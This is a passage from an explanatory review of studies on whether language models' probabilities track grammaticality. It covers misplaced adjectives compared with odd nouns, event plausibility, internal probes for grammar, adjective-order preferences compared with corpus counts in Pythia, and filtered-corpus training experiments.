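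The faulty versions did not rank in the predicted order. The table shows how much more surprising each odd phrase was than the misplaced adjective, with Cohen's d in brackets.

| Model | "cold tears" minus "water cold" | "cold laptops" minus "water cold" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −0.19 (−0.04) | 3.35 (0.77) |
| Gemma 2B | 0.54 (0.13) | 3.72 (0.92) |
| Gemma 7B | 0.59 (0.14) | 3.65 (0.88) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.94 (0.21) | 3.78 (0.87) |
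| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.02 (0.00) | 2.33 (0.47) |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 1.27 (0.26) | 3.82 (0.81) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.96 (0.17) | 3.77 (0.67) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 2.25 (0.44) | 4.75 (0.93) |

In seven of the eight models, the pragmatically odd phrases did not differ significantly from the misplaced adjectives. In the DeepSeek model, the odd phrases were significantly more surprising. The estimates point the same way in six of the other seven models, so a larger experiment might find a small difference there too, but in the opposite direction to the prediction. The semantically odd phrases were significantly more surprising than the misplaced adjectives in all eight models, though the ranges overlap a great deal. If the values follow bell curves, a d of 0.93 means that a randomly chosen semantically odd phrase is more surprising than a randomly chosen misplaced adjective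 about three times in four.

### Does the overlap count against probability?

Leivada and colleagues conclude that probability is not a reliable proxy for grammaticality, because misplaced adjectives do not produce a distinct level of surprisal. They add that claims that models can tell possible from impossible language need support from some other method.

The message-and-grammar account of Hu and colleagues, described in the previous section, predicts this kind of overlap. "A glass of water cold" is an ungrammatical version of a common message, whereas "a glass of cold laptops" is a grammatical version of a message that almost nobody has. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 at "a glass of cold water" comes out as "a glass of water cold". Then "a glass of cold laptops" would be the more probable phrase only if people meant it more than once for every 1,000 times they meant "a glass of cold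 water". They obviously don't, so a perfect model of what people write would also give the laptop phrase a lower probability, and a model that produced the predicted ranking, with the misplaced adjective less probable, would be a worse model of English text.

This is a good defence of the models, but it could fit almost any ranking of the three faulty versions, because nobody has measured how often people want to talk about glasses of tears. It does make one prediction that the same data could test, though not by comparing averages. The penalty for a misplaced adjective should be fairly steady from item to item, because the error is always of the same kind, while the penalty for an odd noun should vary with how odd the message is.

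The two sides agree on more than the title of the 2025 paper suggests. Both accept that probability and grammaticality are different, that low probability can have many causes, and that models consistently assign lower probabilities to faulty phrases. In a 2023 newspaper essay, Chomsky and two co-authors claimed that programs like ChatGPT cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible. Leivada and colleagues use their results to qualify this claim. They found that models can make the distinction to some degree, if "impossible" means a pattern that never occurs in the training data.

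Hu and colleagues take the comparison of "cold water" with "water cold" as evidence about grammar, because the message is the same in both. Leivada and colleagues reply that if an experiment contains only violations of grammar, high surprisal will inevitably coincide with ungrammaticality. Their comparison with salty dishes in the previous section rests on this argument.

The argument works against judging grammaticality from a single probability. It works less well against comparing "cold water" with "water cold", because that comparison could have come out differently. A model that knew only how often each word occurs would give both orders the same probability, and a model trained on text with adjectives after nouns would prefer "water cold". All eight models preferred the English order by a wide margin, so they had learned something about word order. As with "large wooden box", though,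 counting word pairs could produce the same preference. The experiment gives no reason to reject Leivada and colleagues' own explanation, which is that models give low probability to patterns absent from their training data.

Leivada and colleagues also make a weaker argument. Some researchers hold that language models have mastered the form of language but lack knowledge of the world and of social situations. Leivada and colleagues reason that, if so, a model should not treat "a glass of cold tears" as improbable, because its form is correct. But "tears" rarely follows "a glass of cold" in text, and a model can learn that without any knowledge of what people drink.

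### At which word the surprise falls

Each surprisal in the experiment is a total for a whole sequence, so it doesn't show that the surprise arises at different points in different versions. The five versions are identical up to "a glass of", so any difference between their totals comes from what follows. The figures in this table are invented, and they assume that the sentence ends with a full stop that counts towards the total.

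| Surprisal in bits | "cold water" | "cold beer" | "cold tears" | "cold laptops" | "water cold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word after "a glass of" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Second word | 2 | 4 | 13 | 17 | 13 |
| Full stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 19 | 23 | 19 |

In the two odd phrases, all the extra surprisal falls on the noun. "Cold" is as likely as in the control, and the sentence can end normally after the noun. In the misplaced version, the first word is 3 bits less surprising than in the control, because "water" is one of the most likely words after "a glass of". The next word, "cold", is 11 bits more surprising than "water" was in the control, and the full stop is 3 bits more surprising. The total is 11 bits above the control, the same as for "cold tears".

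The full stop matters because "a glass of water cold" can still be part of a grammatical sentence, such as "John was craving a glass of water cold enough to hurt his teeth". Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, define the critical region of an ungrammatical sentence as the point where no grammatical continuation is left. By that definition, the misplaced adjective becomes an error only when the sentence ends or continues in a way that rules out a phrase like "cold enough to hurt his teeth". If the total leaves out the full stop, it covers only the beginning of a possible sentence.

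English also puts adjectives after the words they describe in other constructions. "John was craving something cold" is correct, while "cold something" would be wrong. People drink their water cold, and in speech someone might ask for "a glass of water, cold". Each of these patterns somewhat raises the probability a model gives to "cold" after "water" or a similar word, which lowers the penalty for the misplaced adjective. Leivada and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that adjectives normally follow nouns in Spanish and most of the models they tested were trained on text in several languages. They also note that their experiment includes only one type of violation of each kind, so another word order error might have produced a different result.

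### Do people find the misplaced adjective worse?

The predicted ranking depends on "water cold" disrupting reading more than "cold laptops" does. Leivada and colleagues support this with their argument about parsing, not with ratings from readers. Yet they criticise a study of impossible languages for lacking human comparisons, arguing that without them nobody can tell whether models and people reject the same sentences.

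Research on reading gives a reason to doubt the assumption. People find it hard to reject a sentence in which two neighbouring words are swapped, and they sometimes judge it grammatical. Psychologists call this the transposed-word effect. Kondo and Yano (2026), in *Readers can recognise multiple words at a glance but out of order*, give the example "I met my friend kind at the station", which swaps a noun and adjective just as "a glass of water cold" does.

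The effect has two main explanations. The first is that readers process several words at once and are uncertain about their exact positions, so they perceive them in the expected order. The second is that readers take in the words one at a time, then infer that the writer must have meant the usual order. The second explanation is similar to Hu and colleagues' account. Kondo and Yano tested Japanese readers with a method that shows the words together and leaves little opportunity to read from left to right. They concluded from the readers' responses and pupil size that fast parallel processing can produce the effect. This does not rule out inference as a further cause.

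The effect does not show that "water cold" is grammatical, because a reader who misses the mistake at first would probably reject the phrase on a second look. But Leivada and colleagues ranked phrases by how hard they are to parse, and by that measure a single swap may be one of the easiest faults to overcome. Settling the question would require the same people to rate all five versions.

Recordings of the brain's electrical activity also give little support to the idea that grammatical errors should produce the largest response on a single scale. The N400, a response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word, is larger when the word is unexpected. *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (2020) compares published N400 results with the surprisals of two recurrent networks. One experiment used nouns that were acceptable, wrong in grammar,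 wrong in meaning or wrong in both. The acceptable nouns produced the smallest N400 in readers and the lowest surprisal in both models. Neither measure differed significantly between errors of grammar and errors of meaning.

Early studies linked a different brain response, the P600, to errors of grammar, as *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) describes. If that link is right, readers' brains respond differently to errors of grammar and errors of meaning. Surprisal is a single number that can only be higher or lower. It fails to separate the two kinds of error, but something else in the model might.

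### Impossible events and unlikely ones

"A glass of cold laptops" describes something that could not exist, while "a glass of cold tears" describes something that could. All eight models gave the laptops the higher average surprisal. Models do not always rank the impossible below the unlikely, however. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested this with sentences that differ in one word, which they took from earlier experiments on human readers. One English set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings:

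| Ending | Is the event possible? | Is it typical? | Is the word related to the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

The impossible endings all put a lifeless thing in a role that needs a living one. Michaelov and colleagues compared sentence probabilities in 35 base models and counted a model as correct when it gave the possible event the higher probability. Each English comparison used 154 pairs, and a similar test used 57 Mandarin pairs and only the models trained on Mandarin.

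The models could generally tell typical events from impossible ones. They did worse when the impossible word was related to the context, and worse still when the possible event was unusual. The hardest comparison was between a possible but unrelated word and an impossible but related one, such as "guest" and "medication". All the models scored at or below 50% on it, the level of guessing. They tended to rate "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" as more probable than the same sentence with "explorer" in place of "brake". In the corresponding Mandarin comparison, the models had to choose between a student who hung a maths problem and a student who baffled one, and their average score was again below chance.

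Michaelov and colleagues repeated the English tests on ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points during training. On the hardest comparison, no model rose above chance, and the larger ones if anything got worse as training went on. Scores on the other comparisons generally rose with training, and the largest models finished highest.

Michaelov and colleagues infer that models rely at least partly on how typical an event is and how closely its words are related, and that their knowledge of what is possible is fragile. A statistical analysis of the English pairs supports the first inference, since typicality and relatedness each affected accuracy when the other was taken into account. The frequency of the two words also affected accuracy and had the largest test statistics, and the researchers describe it as a possible confound. Some of the models' apparent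 confusion about events may therefore be a preference for common words.

It is also unclear what a good predictor should do with these sentences. People don't write about explorers or brakes issuing parking tickets, so real text provides hardly any evidence about which sentence should be more probable. Relatedness is usually a sensible guide to the next word, and people rely on it too. In an experiment that Michaelov and colleagues describe, participants read about a visit to an art museum and a wait in a long ___. While reading, they anticipated "painting" more strongly than "toothbrush", although both are impossible endings and people were equally unlikely to suggest them.

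Models do better on a second set of materials, which sorts events into four categories. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible and with yesterday inconceivable. An inconceivable event, like the glass of laptops, makes no sense in any possible world. The researchers found that people readily distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones, and that models' sentence probabilities also differ between the two. The probabilities broadly matched people's ratings of how likely the events were. Frequency is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers estimate that sentences of all four categories occur about equally often in large collections of text.

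The two results are compatible. In all of the hardest pairs of Michaelov and colleagues, relatedness favours the wrong answer, and the four-category set contains no pairs designed to have this effect. Sentence probability seems to follow the plausibility of events when other influences are roughly balanced, but not when one of them strongly favours the less plausible sentence. "Water cold" and "cold laptops" differ in relatedness as well as in the kind of fault. "Water" and "cold" are both related to "a glass of", unlike "laptops". That alone could make "laptops" more surprising, whatever the models have learned about grammar or drinks.

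### Looking inside the models

A word's probability combines everything that affects the model's prediction, so two influences that the model keeps separate internally can look the same in its output. Leivada and colleagues suggest analysing models' internal representations as one way to go further. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this for the four categories of event in *Is This Just Fantasy?*. They gave a model pairs of sentences, such as a probable and an impossible one, and recorded its internal activations at the final full stop. They subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction in activation space. They then classified each new pair by checking which sentence lay further along that direction.

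Lepori and colleagues then tested the directions on sentences from other experiments, including the source of Michaelov and colleagues' English material. In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the directions matched or outperformed sentence probability for every pair of categories, including those in which word associations favour the wrong answer. Results for smaller models were much less clear, and in those models sentence probability was better than the directions at separating probable from inconceivable events. So the larger models contain information about what is possible that their sentence probabilities do not reliably show. They also found preliminary evidence that changing activations along these directions changes what a model writes, which suggests that the model uses the information.

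Li and Kim looked for a comparable direction for grammar. They averaged the activations for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. They tested 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. In all of them, the probe detected some difference at the critical region of a sentence. It detected none at the word just before, where nothing has yet gone wrong.

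Li and Kim also checked whether the probe was only detecting improbable text. They built it from the least probable fifth of the grammatical sentences and the most probable fifth of the ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then fail on new sentences, or even label them backwards. The largest drop in average accuracy for any model was 3.19 percentage points.

Li and Kim also ran a test that comes close to the contrast between "water cold" and "cold laptops". They used SCaMP, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical versions of both sensible and nonsensical sentences. The nonsensical ones break a verb's requirements about what can fill its roles, much as laptops break the requirements of a glass. If the probe responded to any kind of oddness, it should do badly on these, because even the grammatical ones are odd. Li and Kim built the probe from sensible sentences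 only, yet its accuracy was on average only 1.06 points lower on nonsensical sentences than on sensible ones.

The separation between grammar and other properties, such as plausibility and truth, is not complete. Probes for grammar succeeded on 11.2% of the tests of these properties, compared with 55.9% of the tests of other grammatical phenomena. When Li and Kim removed the part of the grammar direction shared with these properties, the probe worked about as well as before. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, whose probe scores also correlated only weakly with sentence probability.

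Older evidence suggests that models process the two kinds of fault at different stages. *How is BERT surprised?* measures how unusual the activations were at each layer of RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Grammatical errors such as wrong word forms stood out from the third or fourth layer, and errors of meaning only from about the ninth. Violations of common sense did not stand out at any layer.

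These findings weaken the inference that a model does not distinguish the faults because their probabilities overlap, but the signal Li and Kim found is modest. Even in the five models with the strongest signal, the probe classified about two thirds of English sentences correctly, compared with half by guessing. None of Li and Kim's tests directly compares a phrase like "a glass of water cold" with one like "a glass of cold laptops". Li and Kim also did not show that models use the grammar direction when they predict words. The simplest next step would be to add "a glass of laptops cold" to the original experiment. If a model has learned where adjectives go, reversing the order should lower the probability by about the same factor for laptops as for water, even though neither phrase about laptops is likely to appear in its training text.

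## Does a model that prefers "large wooden box" only repeat what it has counted?

English speakers usually say "a large wooden box" and rarely "a wooden large box", but the second phrase is not clearly a mistake. Both adjectives stand before the noun, where English adjectives normally go, unlike "cold" in "a glass of water cold". Speakers just prefer the other order, which linguists call an adjective order preference. Researchers can search some models' training text, count how often each order occurs, and check whether the models have learned anything beyond the counts.

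### What decides the order of adjectives?

One account sorts adjectives into classes and ranks the classes. In 1982 the linguist R. M. W. Dixon put value first, followed by dimension, physical property, speed, human propensity, age and colour, which gives "a large brown desk". *Selective impairment of adjective order constraints as overeager abstraction* (Vandekerckhove, Sandra and Daelemans, 2013) cites reading experiments in which people slowed down at the second adjective when a pair broke this order. But a ranking describes the pattern without explaining why size comes before colour. Scontras, Degen and Goodman (2019) add in *On the grammatical source of adjective ordering preferences* that a fixed ranking would make every order either right or wrong, whereas people's preferences vary in strength.

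Scontras and colleagues favour subjectivity as the explanation for adjective order. An adjective is subjective to the extent that two people can disagree about whether it applies without either being wrong. People can easily disagree in this way about "small", but hardly at all about "cardboard". In their experiments, people preferred phrases with the more subjective adjective further from the noun, and the preference was stronger when the two adjectives differed more in subjectivity.

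They suggest that this order helps listeners identify the right object. In "small brown box", the adjective nearest the noun applies first, so "brown" narrows down the boxes and "small" then narrows down the brown ones. The first adjective applied has to sort the most objects, so it gives speaker and listener the most chances to disagree. Suppose there are three boxes, one small, one brown and one both. Scontras and colleagues use people's subjectivity ratings as the chance of misjudging a box, 0.20 for "brown" and 0.64 for "small". In the usual order, "brown" sorts three boxes and "small" sorts two, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.8³ × 0.36², or 0.93. In the reverse order it is 1 − 0.36³ × 0.8², or 0.97. The difference is small, and the error rates are only illustrative. In a fuller version of the model, the usual order gave listeners a better chance of picking out the right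 object in 93% of 103,740 simulated cases.

Another explanation goes back to the grammarian Henry Sweet, who wrote in 1898 that the adjective most closely connected with the noun in meaning comes nearest to it. Linguists now often measure this closeness by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, n) = log [ P(a, n) / (P(a) × P(n)) ]

In the PMI formula, P(a, n) is the probability that a randomly chosen adjective–noun pair consists of adjective a and noun n, and the denominator is what that probability would be if adjectives and nouns combined at random. Suppose a collection has a million such pairs, of which 1,000 contain "box", 2,000 contain "wooden" and 20,000 contain "large". By chance, we would expect "wooden box" twice and "large box" 20 times. If the collection has 64 wooden boxes and 40 large ones, the PMI is 5 bits for "wooden" and 1 bit for "large", so "wooden" should go next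 to the noun. Futrell, Dyer and Scontras (2020), in *What Determines the Order of Adjectives in English?*, connect this to the limits of memory, since words that help to predict each other are easier to process when they are close together.

Subjectivity and PMI each correctly predicted the adjective order in about 66% of 41,822 phrases from web pages, where guessing would get about half. Combining them reached at best 72.3%. PMI was right about fixed expressions such as "dark ulterior motives", where "ulterior motives" belongs together. Subjectivity did better on phrases such as "dear sick friend", in which an adjective splits up the common expression "dear friend".

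*Evaluating a Century of Progress on the Cognitive Science of Adjective Ordering* (Dyer, Torres et al., 2023) extended the comparison to eight predictors and 32 languages. For languages that put adjectives before the noun, the best combination of predictors predicted 71% of the orders people had used, against 51% for a random baseline. The figure for English alone was also 71%. A neural network trained on examples of ordered adjectives, with only the words' vectors as input, reached 88%. It could generalise to new pairs through similar words, but it doesn't explain why people prefer one order. None of these predictors uses the surrounding text, although a contrast can reverse the preference, as when someone with several large boxes asks for the wooden large one.

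### How the models compare with the explanations

Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024), in *Black Big Boxes*, asked whether language models have learned something about adjective order that these explanations miss. They started with 2,678 sentences and expanded the set to 9,396 in a 2026 revision. The main accuracy figures here come from the revision, and most of the finer breakdowns from the first version.

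Each sentence contains a noun with two adjectives before it. Jumelet and colleagues found the sentences automatically, with a program that analyses grammatical structure, in text that included books, Wikipedia articles and transcribed conversations. They then made a copy of each sentence with the adjectives swapped, changing "a" to "an" where necessary, so that "a full athletic scholarship" became "an athletic full scholarship". A model's preference score for a phrase is

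score = log P(A₁A₂N | C) − log P(A₂A₁N | C)

A₁ and A₂ are the adjectives in their original order, N is the noun, and C is the text before the phrase, which is just "The" in the test without context. A positive score means the model favours the original order, and accuracy is the share of sentences with a positive score. In the first section's worked example, "the large wooden box" was 100 times as probable as "the wooden large box", which gives a score of 6.6 bits.

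Jumelet and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the Pile, a public, searchable collection of about 300 billion tokens, so the researchers could compare a model's preferences with counts of word sequences in its training text.

| Predictor | Agreement with the original order |
|---|---|
| Pythia, with the preceding text | 91.7% |
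| Pythia, without context | 88.1% |
| Counts of the two adjectives in each order | 86.8% |
| Counts of the whole three-word phrase | 76.7% |
| Subjectivity | 69.3% |
| Pointwise mutual information | 62.4% |

Four newer models scored between 89% and 91%, so the result is not specific to Pythia. In the first version of the study, which had higher scores overall, even the smallest Pythia model reached 89.6% with context. Accuracy stopped rising at about a billion parameters, though the preferences kept getting stronger in larger models. The models also learned the preference early; the 1.4-billion-parameter model had most of it after 1.4% of its training.

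Subjectivity and PMI are much less accurate than the models, but the comparison is not quite even. Only some of the pairs had subjectivity ratings (1,005 of the 2,678 in the first version). Jumelet and colleagues also tested each explanation separately, although Futrell and colleagues and Dyer and colleagues had found that the explanations work better together. A combination that got about 71% right would still be well below 88%.

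### How much the counts explain

To turn counts into a score like the model's, Jumelet and colleagues take the difference between the logarithms of the two counts:

log count ratio = log #(A₁A₂) − log #(A₂A₁)

The symbol # is the number of times a sequence occurs in the Pile. Suppose "large wooden" occurs 3,200 times and "wooden large" 50 times. The first order is 64 times as common, so the log count ratio is 6 bits and the prediction is "large wooden". If "large wooden box" occurs 40 times and "wooden large box" never does, the counts still predict the right order, although the ratio needs some adjustment because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If neither phrase occurs, the counts give no prediction. Many three-word phrases are missing from the Pile, which is why counts of longer phrases do worse than counts of shorter ones.

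A table of adjective-pair counts alone gets 86.8% of the orders right, only 1.3 points less than Pythia without context. That is a net difference of about 120 of the 9,396 sentences. In the first version, Jumelet and colleagues also reported a rank correlation of 0.58 between the size of Pythia's preferences and the log count ratio. These results support the reading that the model is just counting.

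The 86.8% shows that stored counts could solve most of the test, which makes the test a poor way to find out whether Pythia relies on them. The people who wrote the Pile and the people who wrote the test sentences share the same adjective-order preferences, so any system that had learned those preferences would agree with the counts, however it had learned them. A speaker who ordered adjectives strictly by subjectivity would also agree with the counts wherever subjectivity governs the order.

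A model that only repeated counts would probably match both which order is more common in text and by how much. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this for binomials, which are pairs joined by a word like "and" in a conventional order, such as "salt and pepper". In several languages, models reliably preferred the order that was more common in text, but they matched the strength of the preference less consistently. The strength could still be recovered from the models' internal activations, and shifting the activations along the corresponding direction changed which order the models preferred. The models therefore probably don't just store a table of counts, but a model that had learned the counts imperfectly might behave in much the same way.

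### Pairs that the model has not yet seen

The clearest way to test whether a model only repeats stored counts is to use pairs missing from its training text, but the Pile is so large that only 39 of the 9,396 pairs never occur in it. An accuracy of 85% on 39 pairs would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Jumelet and colleagues could have searched for rarer pairs, but then they would have needed many people's judgments to establish which order was usual.

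Jumelet and colleagues tested Pythia models at earlier stages of training. They could do this because Pythia's developers saved copies of each model along the way and published the order in which the models received the text. Jumelet and colleagues searched the first 10% of that text, 29.4 billion tokens, and recorded when each adjective pair appeared. They then tested each saved copy on the pairs that had not yet appeared in its training text in either order. Accuracy on these pairs peaked at about 85% for both the 70-million-parameter model and the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Relying on counts of the pairs would give 50%, and putting the more frequent adjective first gave 60.5% on the whole set in the first version.

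This is good evidence that the models do more than store adjective pairs, but accuracy on unseen pairs peaked at 85% and then fell as training went on. Meanwhile, the group of unseen pairs shrank from 6% of the set to 1.3%, or from about 160 pairs to about 35. The remaining pairs were the rarest, so their order may have been harder to predict, or the models may have come to rely more on memory. These explanations can't be separated with this data because both the set of pairs and the models changed.

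A model can also learn the order of two adjectives that never appear side by side in its training text. "A large old wooden box" puts "large" before "wooden", but a count of adjacent words would miss it. Jumelet and colleagues suggest the more direct test of removing every sentence with two adjectives from the training text. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, trained models without phrases that combine different kinds of modifier, but they left runs of adjectives intact.

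The models could also have reached 85% on the unseen pairs either by generalising from similar words or by following a rule about classes of adjective. Models can at least use such classes when they work through a problem in text. In a test from *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), models saw between 50 and 250 sentences from an invented variant of English with a shuffled order of adjective classes, then had to work out the new order and find the correct sentences among ten others. Some of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, worked out part of the new order correctly but still chose their answers by the standard English order. Although they could describe an order in terms of classes, the probabilities behind "large wooden box" may not come from those classes.

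### Where the surrounding text helps

A count of adjective pairs is the same in every sentence, so any improvement from context cannot come from these counts. Context raised Pythia's accuracy from 88.1% to 91.7%. In the first version, the text before the phrase increased the score in 65.1% of sentences, while text from other sentences increased it in only 39.6%. The gain therefore depends on information specific to the sentence, rather than on having more text.

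Without context, the two adjectives were on average equally probable as the first word of the phrase. Given the preceding text, the adjective that actually came first was more probable, so part of the effect appeared before either adjective was out of place. The largest difference in probability between the two orders came at the second adjective, and the noun was also more probable after the usual order.

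After looking through individual cases, Jumelet and colleagues suggest that context affects adjective order in two ways. If an earlier phrase in the sentence has its adjectives in an unusual order, the next phrase can follow that order. A property that the sentence is about also tends to move to the front. After "They asked my favourite color of houses and I said I liked", the 1.4-billion-parameter model preferred "red small houses" to "small red houses". When the question was about size, it preferred "small red houses", by a wider margin. One would expect this kind of reversal from a rule about meaning. But mentioning colour also makes a colour word more likely to come next, and a model could learn that association without learning anything about adjective order. A few chosen sentences are not enough to show which explanation is right.

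Memory may also account for some of the gain. Jumelet and colleagues list five examples in which context helps the most, and three of them are quotations, from Shakespeare ("to busy giddy minds"), *The Lord of the Rings* ("to bandy crooked words") and a speech by Theodore Roosevelt ("mere easy peace"). A model trained on these passages may be continuing them from memory. The first two do not show an ordinary preference for one adjective order, because "busy" and "bandy" are verbs that the program mislabelled as adjectives. These are extreme examples, and most of the sentences are not famous, but nobody has measured how much of the 3.6-point gain comes from memorised text.

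Models predict order poorly for the adjective pairs whose order varies most, even when given the preceding text. Jumelet and colleagues measured this variation by entropy, which is 0 bits if a pair occurs in only one order and 1 bit if it occurs equally often in both. A pair with a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits. Counts are of little use for pairs near 1 bit, so a model that understood well how meaning and context affect order should have its clearest advantage there. The models tested do not, so the overall improvement from context is limited evidence that they have this knowledge.

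A more charitable explanation of the result is that speakers may choose almost freely between some of these orders, in which case no predictor could do well on them. The score also uses only the context before the phrase, so in "Take a wooden large box, not a plastic one", it leaves out "not a plastic one", which explains the unusual order.

### Do people count too?

A language model that relies on both stored sequences and generalisation is not necessarily different from people. Jumelet and colleagues cite linguistic research suggesting that speakers reuse familiar word combinations as well as applying abstract principles. They note that nobody has measured the balance between the two for adjective order. A model could even differ from people by generalising more than they do.

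A simulation by Vandekerckhove and colleagues shows how much of people's behaviour might be explained without stored classes. They reanalysed a 2009 study of patients with brain lesions. Five of the patients picked the usual order only 70% of the time when choosing between phrases like "a big brown dog" and "a brown big dog". The other participants, some of whom also had lesions, picked it 95% of the time. But the same five patients almost always chose "a cool light rain" over "rain light cool a". The original researchers concluded that these patients had lost the rules that connect classes of meaning to adjective order, but had kept their knowledge of the classes and of basic syntax.

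Vandekerckhove and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a bigram model trained on 10 million words, far less text than the Pile. When a word pair was missing from the text, the model used counts for similar words, meaning words that tended to be followed by the same words. For example, "nice small" never occurred in the text, but "nice large" did, and "large" was the word most similar to "small". The model could therefore give "a nice small cup" a probability above zero, while "a small nice cup" got one only after the model used much less similar words. The model had to use similar words to compare the two orders for 69 of the 70 phrases.

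When the model drew only on the most similar words, it chose the usual adjective order 87% of the time. When Vandekerckhove and colleagues made it draw on thousands of less similar words, its score fell to 67%, close to the patients' 70%, but it still got every item right in the test with "rain light cool a". They concluded that the patients generalise too broadly. Drawing on too many words blurs the differences between adjectives long before it blurs the difference between adjectives and nouns. A single mechanism could then explain both results, without separate stores of rules and classes.

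The match makes this explanation possible, but other mechanisms could produce similar scores, and unimpaired people did better than the model. The phrases that best withstood broad generalisation in the model were also those the patients tended to get right. This supports the account, but there were only five patients. Children's speech is harder to interpret. According to Scontras and colleagues, an analysis of what children hear and say found that they have abstract knowledge of adjective order by age four. The simulation raises the question of whether borrowing from similar words would look equally abstract in such data.

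The simulation shows that a language model's getting the order right for an unseen pair is weak evidence that it follows a rule, because even a model that looks back only one word can often do so by drawing on similar words. It also shows that this method is not obviously different from what people do, so "just counting" can mislead if it suggests that people must be doing something else.

It is also unclear how well a person would do on the test that Jumelet and colleagues gave the models. The test scores a model as correct only when it prefers the order that the original writer or speaker used. For example, Pythia was marked wrong for preferring "they got these old wooden chairs" to "they got these wooden old chairs", and "the basic grammatical rules" to "the grammatical basic rules". Most English speakers would probably make the same choices.

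No one has asked people to choose the order in these sentences, so the highest achievable score is unknown. The 2009 study gives only a rough indication. All 19 people in its control group chose the same order for 44 of the 70 phrases, but only 63% preferred "a long slow train" to "a slow long train". The researchers made up those short phrases, and real sentences contain more unusual choices. The largest Pythia model is already as good as a person on this test if people would agree with the original order about 92% of the time, but it still lacks something that people use if they would agree 98% of the time.

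## Can a model prefer an order it has never seen?

The Pythia test on unseen adjective pairs was hard to interpret because both the models and the set of pairs changed during training. Filtered-corpus training is a cleaner test. Researchers use a program to find every example of a construction in a body of text, delete or rewrite those examples, and train a new model on the resulting text. They then compare the probabilities the model gives to the usual order and to a wrong one. If the model prefers the usual order, it can't have learned the preference by storing examples of the construction.

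Research on how children learn language supplies two useful terms. As *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) explains, direct evidence for a construction is an example of someone using it, while indirect evidence is anything else from which a learner could infer that the language allows it. Filtering removes the direct evidence and leaves the indirect evidence in place. Patil and colleagues, who gave the method its name in 2024, applied it to 15 grammatical phenomena of English. Removing all the direct evidence generally had only modest effects, according to Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*

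Each change to the training text requires a new model, so the models in these experiments are small. None has more than 350 million parameters, and each is trained on about 100 million words or fewer, a tiny fraction of the text used to train commercial models. One advantage is that 100 million words is closer to the amount of language a person might come across.

### "Two fluffy dogs" and "fluffy two dogs"

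Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld applied the method to phrases such as "those two fluffy dogs". English puts a demonstrative ("this" or "those") first, then a numeral, then an adjective, then the noun. This order follows the way the meanings combine. "Fluffy" describes the dogs, "two" gives the number of fluffy dogs, and "those" points to the two fluffy dogs. "Fluffy two dogs" is clearly wrong in English, unlike "wooden large box".

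The researchers started with English Wikipedia. They used a program that analyses grammatical structure to find every noun phrase with more than one of the three kinds of modifier, and replaced each sentence containing one with versions that had only one modifier per noun. For example, a sentence about "two fluffy dogs" would become one about "two dogs" and another about "fluffy dogs". They replaced about 148,000 of the six million sentences. On the resulting text of about 100 million tokens, they trained models of three sizes, five of each from different random starting points.

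The test used 50 real phrases for each pair of modifier types, each matched with a wrong version that swapped the two modifiers. A model was correct if it gave the original phrase the higher probability after the same preceding text. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Parameters | All 150 phrases | Demonstrative and numeral | Average of the other two types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 million | 76.0% | 94% | 67% |
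| 110 million | 73.3% | 94% | 63% |
| 350 million | 70.0% | 80% | 65% |

Most of the success comes from phrases like "those two dogs". For the other types, the models did better than guessing but got about a third of the phrases wrong. They also typically rated the usual order only two or three times as probable as the wrong one. The decline with size could be due to chance, since a score based on 150 phrases has a margin of error of about 7 points. The larger models were also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, so we can learn little from the experiment about how a larger model trained on more text would do.

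Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld modelled their test on experiments in which people learned phrases with a single modifier in an invented language and then had to produce phrases with two. The participants reliably chose orders that follow the meaning, even when their native language used a different order. People usually show the strongest preference when the two modifiers are a demonstrative and an adjective, but the models showed their weakest preference for that pair. The models therefore share people's general preference, but perhaps for different reasons.

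Pointwise mutual information between modifier and noun does not explain the preference well, though it seemed a likely source. In the training text, it averaged 3.24 for adjectives, 2.59 for numerals and 0.82 for demonstratives. Placing modifiers with higher averages closer to the noun gives the English order, but for individual phrases the prediction agreed with the models' choices only 52% to 54% of the time. The averages also predict the wrong pattern of strengths. The gap is largest between adjectives and demonstratives, so the preference should be strongest there, as it is in people, but the models do not show this pattern.

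Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld suggest that the models may rely on more abstract structural information, but they did not look for it inside the models. The filter also left a simpler clue in the text. It did not count "the" and "a" as modifiers, so phrases such as "the two dogs" and "the fluffy dogs" remained, and a model that treats "those" much like "the" could infer that "those" comes before a numeral or an adjective. This can't be the whole explanation, because it should help with adjectives as much as with numerals, and it doesn't explain the order of "two fluffy dogs". The researchers also checked for a more obvious leak, sentences like "Those two were very fast", and found none.

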